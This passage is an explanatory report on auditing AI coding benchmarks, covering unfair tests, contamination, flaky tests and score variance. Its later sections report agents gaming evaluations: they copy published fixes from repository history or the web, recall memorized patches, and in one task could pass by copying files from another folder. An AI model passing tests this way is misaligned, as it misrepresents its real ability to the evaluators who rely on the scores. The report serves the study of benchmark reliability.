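Mutation testing can't reveal an unfair requirement, so auditors have to compare each task's description with its tests and judge whether a correct solution could fail. OpenAI has audited coding benchmarks this way three times since 2024. Benchmark makers and independent researchers have also run audits, and language models now do much of the reading. The share of tasks rejected ranges from 5% to 68%, largely because auditors chose tasks differently and required different amounts of agreement before counting a flaw.

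### The screening behind SWE-bench Verified

For its 2024 review, OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from SWE-bench. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test prospective reviewers. The 93 reviewers were experienced in Python but didn't necessarily know the projects, so OpenAI gave them time to study each codebase.

Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague to be fair and on whether its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. Developers could also report other serious problems, such as tests that are easy to game.

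OpenAI then used the most severe of the three ratings. By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had overly vague descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons, which left about 540. It chose 500 of them, including as many as possible that developers expected to take more than an hour.

These percentages probably overstate the problem, because one developer's objection was enough to remove a task. OpenAI thought the filter was likely too strict. To see how much this rule matters, suppose each reviewer independently objects to 10% of fair tasks and 70% of unfair ones.

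| Objections needed to discard a task | Share of fair tasks discarded | Share of unfair tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| One of three reviewers | 27% | 97% |
| Two of three | 3% | 78% |
| All three | 0.1% | 34% |

The first rule suits a benchmark maker who has plenty of tasks and loses little by discarding a fair one, but it is a poor way to measure how common unfair tasks are. If half the tasks in the pool were unfair, these hypothetical reviewers would discard 62% of the pool, close to OpenAI's figure for unfair tests. Fewer than 4% of the tasks they kept would be unfair.

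### Reviewing the tasks that models fail

Later audits found more flaws in SWE-bench Verified. For the Epoch AI report *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 to be invalid. If the same rate held for the other unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, the figure would be 10%. Brand and Denain judged the tasks strictly to get an upper bound, and they put the true share between 5% and 10%.

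OpenAI's February 2026 audit was larger and found more problems. At least six engineers separately reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, and another team checked every problem that any engineer reported. OpenAI judged 82 of the tasks flawed, of which 49 enforced implementation details, 26 tested unrequested functionality and seven had other problems.

This puts the flawed share of the whole benchmark at 16.4% or more. OpenAI may also have missed flaws among the 138 tasks, because the second team checked only the problems that engineers had reported. This check could remove false alarms but could not find flaws that all the engineers had overlooked.

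A rate of 16.4% is more than four times what the imaginary reviewers would have left behind. Either the developers in 2024 each caught fewer flaws than those reviewers, or they tended to miss the same ones. Shared misses probably explain at least part of the difference, because a hidden name such as `get_annotation` is easy to overlook until someone writes a working solution without it. Similarly, when Dan and colleagues had a language model examine failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, it flagged 39 tasks that an earlier comparison of descriptions, tests and reference patches had missed.

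Auditing failed tasks is a good way to find false rejections, which always appear as failures, but it will mostly miss false acceptances, which appear as passes. The February audit's two main categories were both ways of rejecting correct work, so its results provide some evidence about β but almost none about α, even though Wang, Pradel and Liu had estimated that about 11% of accepted patches on the same benchmark were wrong.

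Removing the tasks that such an audit finds can also make scores less accurate. Agents mostly failed the removed tasks, so scores go up, while any incorrect solutions that passed the remaining tasks still count. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an agent that looks for several kinds of flaw, including overly lenient tests. Filtering out the tasks it flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some of that increase probably corrects scores that were too low, but the increase doesn't show that the new scores are right.

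### Checking every task with two language models

Aggarwal and Hu avoided the sampling problem, at least for false rejections, by auditing whole benchmarks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, but not the repository or the reference patch, and had them score from 1 to 4 how far the tests went beyond what the description settled. They counted a task as flawed only if both models gave it at least a 3.

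They first tried this on 206 tasks that earlier evidence had marked as fair or unfair. The unfair ones included tasks for which all three of OpenAI's 2024 reviewers thought the tests might reject valid solutions. The fair ones were the 94 tasks mentioned earlier, which reviewers had cleared and nearly all leading agents had solved. Both models flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 94% and 18%, so requiring the models to agree removed most of its false alarms while missing only slightly more unfair tasks.

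Across the whole of SWE-bench Verified, the two models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The correction from epidemiology applies here too, with flagged tasks in place of positive test results. Using the measured error rates, it gives

(0.234 − 0.043)/(0.893 − 0.043) = 22.5%

so the estimate hardly changes. This assumes that the two models are as accurate on ordinary tasks as on the clear cases used to check them, and they probably aren't. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is

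κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often two reviewers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the clear cases, the two models agreed 91% of the time, against about 50% by chance, so κ was 0.82. Over all of Verified it was only 0.61, which suggests many borderline tasks. If the models wrongly flagged 10% of fair tasks instead of 4%, the corrected estimate would fall to about 17%, close to OpenAI's minimum.

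The flagged tasks are mostly ones that agents fail. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of them solved. Starting with failures, as OpenAI did, was therefore an efficient way to find tests that reject correct work, but it could not give an unbiased estimate for the whole benchmark.

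The regrading with loosened tests, described earlier, gives a rough idea of how much these tasks lower scores. If every patch that passed the loosened tests were correct, the median submission in the top 30 would gain 45 tasks, or nine percentage points, and the largest gain would be 12 points. If an agent had 375 correct patches that passed and another 45 that the tests wrongly rejected, β would be 45/420, or about 11%. Because the regrading gives only an upper bound, the real rate on these tasks should be lower.

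### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or 35%. That figure is less certain than the one for Verified because there was no set of known fair tasks to show how often the models wrongly flagged one. They also caught a smaller share of the known unfair tasks, 78% compared with 97% of those left out of Verified.

OpenAI had reached a similar figure in July 2026 using a different method. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

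Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task several times. They could read the repository, run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken.

Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an initial view from the description, tests and reference patch before they saw the filter's analysis or any attempts. They then gave the task a label and a severity rating, and disagreements went to further review. The engineers identified 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI combined the two results into its estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken.

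Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so flaws in those tasks don't appear in either total. The engineers also weren't a fully independent check on the machines, because they worked only on tasks the filter had chosen and saw its reasoning before labeling them.

OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments about the type of flaw, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description, overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* presented this more broadly, as the share of cases in which both sides agreed, but two reviewers can agree that a task is broken and give different reasons. A task can also have several flaws, and the engineers chose more than one label more often than the agents did.

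The totals limit how often the two groups could have agreed on whether a task was broken. If the engineers' 249 tasks included all 200 that the agent-assisted review had identified, the groups agreed on 237 of the 286, or 83%. If the two lists overlapped as little as possible, they agreed on 57%. The true figure is probably nearer 83%, because OpenAI says that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. But both groups called most of the tasks broken, so they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, and even 83% agreement would give a κ of only about 0.5.

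The engineers and the agent-assisted review differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers judged these to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with only 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI describes the agent-assisted labels as conservative. One likely reason for the gap is that a reviewer can spot an overly strict test when a reasonable patch fails it, but to notice a missing test, the reviewer has to think of something the existing tests don't try. Egashira and colleagues found that models often fail to do this when they write test suites.

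Both figures are probably too low. The filter selected tasks for closer review partly based on failures, and a task with very weak tests may produce few of them. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points, although some of their new tests may have been too strict.

### The makers' revision

Scale AI published a revised benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, with Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it, but they repaired 391 of the 731 original tasks and removed another 89, about two thirds of the total.

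After several rounds of repairs, two audits by language models flagged 200 of the benchmark's tasks. To decide whether the flags were right, 23 engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per task. They had to cite the line of code or text that supported each decision. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of the rejected flags claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. A final review of the whole benchmark led to changes in another 340 tasks.

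| Main flaw | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The two-thirds figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. More than half the repairs were to the grading software or environment, and many of these only limited which tests the harness ran. Excluding grading and environment repairs, along with those classed as "other", leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two lists may contain different tasks.

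Only 34 tasks, or 4.7%, had insufficient tests as their main flaw. This is closer to the 4.1% found by OpenAI's agent-assisted review than to the 9.4% found by its engineers. Dan and colleagues also relied on models to decide which tasks the engineers should examine, so they may have missed some of the same weak tests. They removed nearly all the tasks in this group rather than write new tests.

Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 of which every agent setup had failed before. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15. Across the 642 tasks in the new version, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and at least one leading model solved every task.

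The best score OpenAI had reported on the original version was 80.3%. We can't attribute the whole difference to flawed tasks, because the scores come from different sets of tasks and probably different models, and the new instructions give some details that agents previously had to work out. Models may also have memorized some of the fixes, which are public. Still, the best agents fail fewer than one task in a hundred on the revised version, so it is unlikely that SWE-Bench Pro's remaining tasks were simply too hard for them.

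### Terminal-Bench and the problems users report

Terminal-Bench's hand-written tasks also had many flaws. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 with automated checks and a language model, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). After repairs, scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. The agents' ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between old and new.

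Terminal-Bench (2026) describes the repairs in its announcement of version 2.1. Nine tasks relied on outside software or data that had changed since the benchmark came out. Another eight didn't allow enough computing resources for at least one valid approach. Other tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests expected the Spark SQL dialect. After the repairs, agents could solve every task at least some of the time.

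All three kinds of defect tend to make good solutions fail. This may partly reflect how the makers learned of them, since many of the fixes began with reports from users. The Chinese AI company Z.AI, for example, contributed to the repair of 11 tasks. Users have good reason to complain when their agent fails unfairly, but few will investigate a pass it didn't deserve.

*Every Benchmark is Broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that looked for undeserved passes in version 2.0. Its author gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, worked solution and tests for each task and asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. The model gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The author checked these by hand, decided that two were false alarms, didn't feel qualified to judge three and confirmed the other ten, which make up 11% of the benchmark. In one, an agent was supposed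 to recover lost changes from a project's history but could pass by copying files from another folder.

The makers of Terminal-Bench had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had used an agent to look for ways to cheat. A single model, given the right question, still found problems they had missed. The count is less certain than the counts from OpenAI's audits because only one person confirmed the cases. The author was also a research fellow at Fulcrum, a company that has built a system for such audits.

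### How reliable machine reviewers are

A good way to test a machine auditor is to check whether it finds problems that benchmark makers have already decided to fix. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' agent had found 14 of the 21 separate problems addressed by the fixes proposed for Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 17 counting partial matches. Human reviewers fully confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 serious problems that the agent had reported in SWE-bench Verified. They confirmed 73% of a wider sample from 12 benchmarks.

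The auditor found serious problems in 8.5% more tasks on average when it had records of agents' attempts than when it read only the task and its tests. But the two methods often disagreed, and only about half of the serious problems found with the records were also rated serious without them. An auditor can miss a flaw because it lacks evidence, even when its reasoning is sound.

Models also seem better at judging descriptions than tests. Aggarwal and Hu report that an earlier tool called SPICE agreed with the majority of OpenAI's 2024 reviewers on issue clarity for 87.3% of tasks, but on test quality for only 68.5%. They also cite a study showing that auditors often flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Counting any flag on such a task as a success overstated the share of known defects found by up to 54 percentage points. The disagreement over categories in OpenAI's audit therefore matters,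 because repairing the wrong flaw leaves the real one in place.

Judging whether a patch is correct is harder still. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten models reviewed finished implementations without seeing the hidden tests or knowing which model had written the code. Each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of which had passed the hidden tests. Each implementation that failed was matched with one that passed, written by the same model for the same request.

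On average, the ten model reviewers were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The seven lenient models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict ones, all from OpenAI, caught more mistakes but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct implementations. No reviewer had a Youden's J above 0.15. Correcting a score for the errors of a reviewer with a J of 0.15 would multiply the score's random error by nearly seven.

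The experiment was deliberately difficult. An agent had submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so obvious mistakes were probably rare. Some of these implementations may have been correct, because models wrote the task descriptions and a requirement could still be missing from them. Models may be better at auditing benchmarks, where they can compare a description with the tests and often run the code. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of models had a J of about 0.85 on clear cases. The result is still a strong reason not to let a model decide by itself which patches are correct.

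This affects the most direct attempt to measure α and β on SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. It then used a language model to judge all the patches, so it could look for errors among both passes and failures. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

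Sampling tasks at random was the right choice, but 30 tasks is a small sample. Running each one 30 times doesn't help much, because a flawed test usually gives the same wrong result every time. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Yao and colleagues found underspecified descriptions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, even though the tasks were written from scratch and reviewed. This is consistent with Datacurve's low error rates, because a vague description doesn't cause a false rejection if the tests don't check the unclear part.

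Datacurve's rates for SWE-Bench Pro can't apply to every model on the full benchmark. As explained earlier, the best model's score of 80.3% means the tests rejected at most about 20% of its correct patches. Using Datacurve's rates in the correction formula would give that model an impossible success rate of 106%. The sampled tasks may have been worse than average, the judge may have mistaken wrong patches for correct ones, or the best model may have been unusually good at producing what the tests expected.

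## Passing flawed tasks from memory or copied solutions

A model can be unusually good at producing what the tests expect because it has already seen the original fix. Most benchmark tasks come from open-source projects, and AI companies train their models on the same public code, issues and release notes. Researchers call this contamination. On a fair task, remembering the fix saves the model some work. But if the tests require a name that the description never gives, memory may be the only reliable way to pass, so the task measures memory more than skill.

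The task description for django-14725 doesn't explicitly request the `edit_only` parameter. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model inferred that its copy of the code might be older and decided to add the parameter, since hidden tests would check new behaviour. Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Passes on flawed tasks can therefore add about as many percentage points to a score as half a year of apparent progress, since the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

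Later scores are even harder to explain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives Mythos 5 an average of 95.5% on Verified. Even if all its failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged flawed, it passed about 60 of them in an average run. Either many of those tasks were more feasible than OpenAI thought, or the model had help from memory or a published solution.

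The error rates α and β don't capture passes that come from memory or copying. A remembered or copied patch is usually correct, so its pass counts as a correct acceptance. The correction formula therefore still counts it in p, which becomes the share of tasks for which the model can supply a correct patch by any means.

### OpenAI's contamination probe

To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified.

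GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could have learned only from training, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions. OpenAI then manually reviewed the strong examples it published.

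All three models could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini, given only the identifier of a task about usernames, produced the description and the corrected pattern for valid names. Claude recalled a four-line change to Astropy and quoted the comment above it word for word.

GPT-5.2 received part of a Django issue about a login function that made a pointless database query when the username was missing. It recalled exactly the condition that the fix added, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt didn't mention. OpenAI describes the output as the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition too early in the function, so its version would reject a login that supplied, for example, an email address under a label other than "username". A model can evidently remember the key line of a fix and still need some skill to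 use it.

The probe shows that the models had seen some solutions, but it doesn't measure how often they use them when solving tasks. OpenAI gives no count of contaminated tasks, and persistent questioning may bring out details that a model wouldn't recall in normal work. OpenAI does report evidence that models that have seen a task are more likely to solve it, because they have information missing from its description.

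### How much memory raises scores

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task's identifier and a few pieces of its description, then revealed more in stages. Human experts checked the replies for details the models hadn't yet been given. For each model, they found signs of leakage in more than 65% of Verified tasks, including those where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knew the project well could often do. In more than 18% of tasks, the model recalled part of the patch or the tests, which is better evidence of memorization.

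The researchers then disguised the code by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions, rewriting the code near the bug and rewording the issue, without changing how the program behaved. Scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewording the issue had little effect.

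Part of the drop probably reflects lost familiarity with the project rather than lost memory of the answer. In one Django task, the agent submitted the same patch with and without the disguise, but it took 217 actions with the disguise and 37 without it. A programmer who has worked on Django for years has the same advantage, which isn't considered cheating.

To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is only weak evidence that the disguise adds no difficulty, because a drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been just four or five tasks, which random variation could have masked.

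*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove the contaminated tasks instead. It counted a task as contaminated if the model seemed to have trained on the repository and the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. Without these tasks, the top ten submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms. This drop shrank from 40% for submissions in 2023 to 5% for those in 2025. The remaining tasks include some whose fixes developers had replaced before the cutoff, and these may be harder for other reasons.

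Some newer models still rely on memory for some tasks. Endor Labs, a security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on a different coding benchmark and judged that it had cheated on 38 of 200 tasks, almost always by recalling the original fix.

Comparing a model's patch with the reference is an unreliable way to detect memory, because skilled programmers often write the same few lines. The comparison would also miss a model that remembers how a fix works but writes it differently. SWE-bench (2025) reports that, on average, 6.7% of the patches in a Verified submission contain the whole reference change, ignoring comments. The figure ranges from 0 to 13% across submissions, excluding one that was probably a mix-up of files.

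Anthropic's screening uses a Claude model to estimate the probability that each patch came from memory, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's methods. The model gives weight to copied code and distinctive comments but discounts overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same task in separate sessions and checking whether it keeps producing the same solution. An easy fix with only one natural form would also look suspicious on this test, even if the model hadn't memorized it.

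Tasks that are too unfair to measure skill can still help to detect memorized solutions. If a patch contains an arbitrary name that neither the description nor the code suggests, coincidence is much less likely.

### Solutions that agents find during the test

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still find one while it works, sometimes in the issue itself. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67% of successful patches were for tasks whose solution appeared in the issue or its comments.

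Agents have also found published fixes online or in the repository's history, the record of every change to the code. In some versions of these benchmarks, that record still contained later changes, including the one that solved the task. An agent that copies such a fix can pass the tests without doing the work they are meant to measure.

Datacurve looked for copied fixes in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat reports that they accounted for about 18% of the passes by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 25% of those by Opus 4.6 in the reviewed sample. Datacurve found a rate of about 1% for Google's Gemini models and no cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. However, *SWE-Journey* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.6 Sol found a published solution and copied it.

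The coding software company Cursor found much more copying by a later model. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the fix, mostly from the web, in 63% of its successful attempts. After Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

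The share of copied passes exaggerates how much copying raises a score. Opus 4.8 had copied the published fix in about 400 of its 637 passes, but it lost only about 103 passes when it could no longer do so, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without the fix. Results for Opus 4.6 support the same conclusion. Its score changed by less than a point in Cursor's sealed setting. When CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, it scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported using different agent software.

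Restricting internet access can also cut an agent off from legitimate help, such as documentation, so the score drops Cursor reported may overstate the effect of copying. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it removed only the later history from 300 tasks in several programming languages. None of the eight models scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points and Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0.

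In mid-June 2026, before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents. According to The Decoder, it did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. After DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points in the index and overtook Opus 4.8. This change is consistent with rivals having gained more from copying, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and tests.

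Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now scores a pass on either of its two programming benchmarks as zero if the agent obtained the published solution. On Terminal-Bench, an agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself still gets credit.

### More passes than sound tasks on SWE-Bench Pro

Copying may help explain how the best model on SWE-Bench Pro passed more tasks than OpenAI's engineers considered sound. They judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, which leaves 482. The top score of 80.3%, which matches Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5, corresponds to about 587 passes, so at least 105 passes must have been on tasks judged broken.

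Even if the model passed all of the roughly 69 tasks whose main flaw was low-coverage tests, it still passed 36 tasks with some other main flaw. With the lower counts from OpenAI's agent-assisted review (200 broken tasks, about 30 of them with low-coverage tests), that number is 26.

The same calculation for Opus 4.8 shows how much difference copying can make.

| Model and setting | Passes | Minimum on broken tasks | Minimum left after low-coverage tasks |
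|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's score | 587 | 105 | 36 |
| Opus 4.8, before Cursor sealed the environment | 637 | 155 | 86 |
| Opus 4.8, after Cursor sealed it | 534 | 52 | 0 |

Each number is an average or a single result for the whole benchmark, so the broken tasks that a model passes may differ from run to run. The minimums also assume that the model solved every sound task. If the sealed Opus 4.8 failed one sound task in ten, it must have passed about 100 broken ones, and 31 of those passes would still need an explanation. Copying could account for most of Opus 4.8's excess, but probably not all of it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, a different model, in its own setup, so Cursor's result can't show how many of Mythos 5's passes came from copying.

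Memory could account for some of the remaining passes. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination when it probed SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified, and no model produced a complete reference patch word for word. But remembering only a function name or an error message may be enough to pass an unfair test.

Many of the broken tasks may also be possible to pass. The engineers rated the severity of each flaw, but the total of 249 doesn't separate minor flaws from fatal ones. About 180 of the tasks had a main flaw other than low coverage, and 36 passes would be one in five of these. Agents could pass that many through lucky guesses, clues in nearby code, or weak tests in tasks where the engineers thought another flaw was more important. These explanations are less convincing if the model failed many sound tasks. If Mythos 5 failed one in ten sound tasks, it would have passed at least 84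 of the 180, or nearly half.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by examining the passes on broken tasks. If a passing patch lacks the detail that the engineers thought the tests required, the engineers misjudged the task. If the patch includes that detail, the record of the agent's actions may show whether the agent took it from nearby code or a published fix. Rerunning the tasks without later repository history or internet access would be a further check. Epoch AI already runs SWE-bench Verified this way.

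Memory is harder to isolate because sealing the environment doesn't remove it. One option is to replace each unstated name with an equally natural alternative in both the reference patch and the tests. Over many tasks, a model that was guessing should do about as well as before, but one that relied on memory would keep using the original names and fail.

Another way to test for memory or copying is to compare a model's scores on the public and private tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Deng and colleagues collected the private tasks from startups, so models are much less likely to have seen the fixes or to find them online. If the two sets were equally difficult and had similar flaws, a model that did far better on the public tasks would probably be benefiting from memory or copying. OpenAI audited only the public tasks, so someone would first have to check the private ones for flaws.

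## Unstable tests, computing limits and differences between runs

An agent can also fail a fair task that it solved the day before. Such differences, often called noise, have three causes. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. The model also varies between runs, so it may find a bug in one and miss it in another. Finally, the harness limits time and memory, which can stop the agent before it finishes or the tests before they give a result. Averaging over many runs reduces the random variation from all three, but flaky tests and tight limits still make the average too low.

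### Why tests are flaky

Suppose a test starts a job in the background, waits one second and checks the result. If the machine is busy and the job takes two seconds, the test fails even though the code is correct. Researchers call this an asynchronous wait problem. According to *Empirical Analysis of Factors and their Effect on Test Flakiness* (2019), Luo and colleagues studied 201 code changes that fixed flaky tests in open-source projects and attributed 45% of the flakiness to this problem. Another 20% came from concurrency, where the result depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. Test order caused 12%, for example when one test leaves behind a file or setting that changes the result of the next.

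The main causes of flaky tests vary between programming languages. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) cites a study by Gruber and colleagues in which test order caused 59% of the flaky tests in Python projects. Most of the others relied on a network connection or random numbers. In JavaScript, one of the languages in SWE-Bench Pro, concurrency is the main cause and test order matters less.

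Test order is a concern on SWE-bench because all its tasks are in Python and the harness runs only some of each project's test files. A test that relies on something in another file may behave differently in the harness than in the project's full run. The benchmark's makers keep only tests that the reference patch passes, which excludes any test that always fails in the harness but not a flaky test that happened to pass when they checked it.

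### How small failure rates add up

A patch has to pass every test, so even rare failures matter. If each of n tests fails by chance with probability f, independently of the others, a correct patch passes them all with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

If each test fails by chance once in a thousand runs, a correct patch passes all its tests 95% of the time when there are 50 tests, but only 61% of the time when there are 500. The median SWE-bench task has about 50 tests, so at this rate flakiness alone would give a typical task a false rejection rate, β, of about 5%.

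Measured rates of intermittent test failure can be much lower. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) ran projects' tests 64,860 times while measuring energy use and found intermittent failures in 17 runs (0.03%). Seven of the 2,162 software versions were flaky, and one of them failed five of its 30 runs. A benchmark with the same pattern would have few affected tasks, but its scores on those tasks would be unreliable.

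Failures caused by flaky tests make up a larger share of all failures than of all runs, because most runs pass. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2022) cites a study of GitHub projects in which flaky tests caused about 13% of test failures.

Benchmark makers can look for flaky tests by running the reference patch many times, but this works poorly for rare failures. Twenty runs have only a 2% chance of exposing a test that fails once in a thousand runs, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs. Gruber and colleagues also found ordinary reruns ineffective in Python projects, which makes sense if test order is the main cause of flakiness and every rerun uses the same order.

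Rerunning the tests only when a patch fails takes less computing than rerunning them for every patch. If a correct patch fails by chance 5% of the time, it will fail twice in a row only once in 400 attempts, and the model doesn't have to be run again. But some wrong patches also fail only intermittently, and a rerun gives them a second chance to pass. This rule therefore lowers β but slightly raises α.

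### Dependencies that change

A task can also break permanently when a software package, website or online service it uses changes. Buchanan and colleagues call this task drift and found it in 12 of the 28 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that needed repair. Their cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, so the researchers relied on the simpler check of rerunning the known-correct solution to see whether it still passed.

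Drift usually makes correct work fail, but it can also let wrong output pass. In a task called overfull-hbox, a broken build left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so they accepted wrong output. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

Some evaluators leave out tasks that they can't run reliably. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks because checking the solutions requires a public web service. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The score depends on how missing tasks are counted. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks would get 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

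### Differences between runs of the same model

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, usually choosing each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. An agent's early choices affect which files it opens and what it finds in them, so a small difference at the start can change the whole attempt.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs. They combined three models with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

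Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the randomness, because rounding errors and the way servers divide up calculations can still change which token the model produces. In one Django task at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

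Repeated runs can reduce this error. The usual formula for the number of runs needed per agent is

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/d)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference between the agents. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The median σ in the study was 1.5 points, so detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. A single run of each can't reliably show either.

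These models were much weaker than today's best. Scores should become steadier as models improve, since a task that a model solves every time adds no variation.

A stable average can also hide large changes in which tasks a model solves. *SWE-agent* (2024) ran GPT-4 six times on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and the score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%. The model solved about 54 tasks per run, but 98 different tasks at least once across the six runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks in a typical run with one of the agent programs. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

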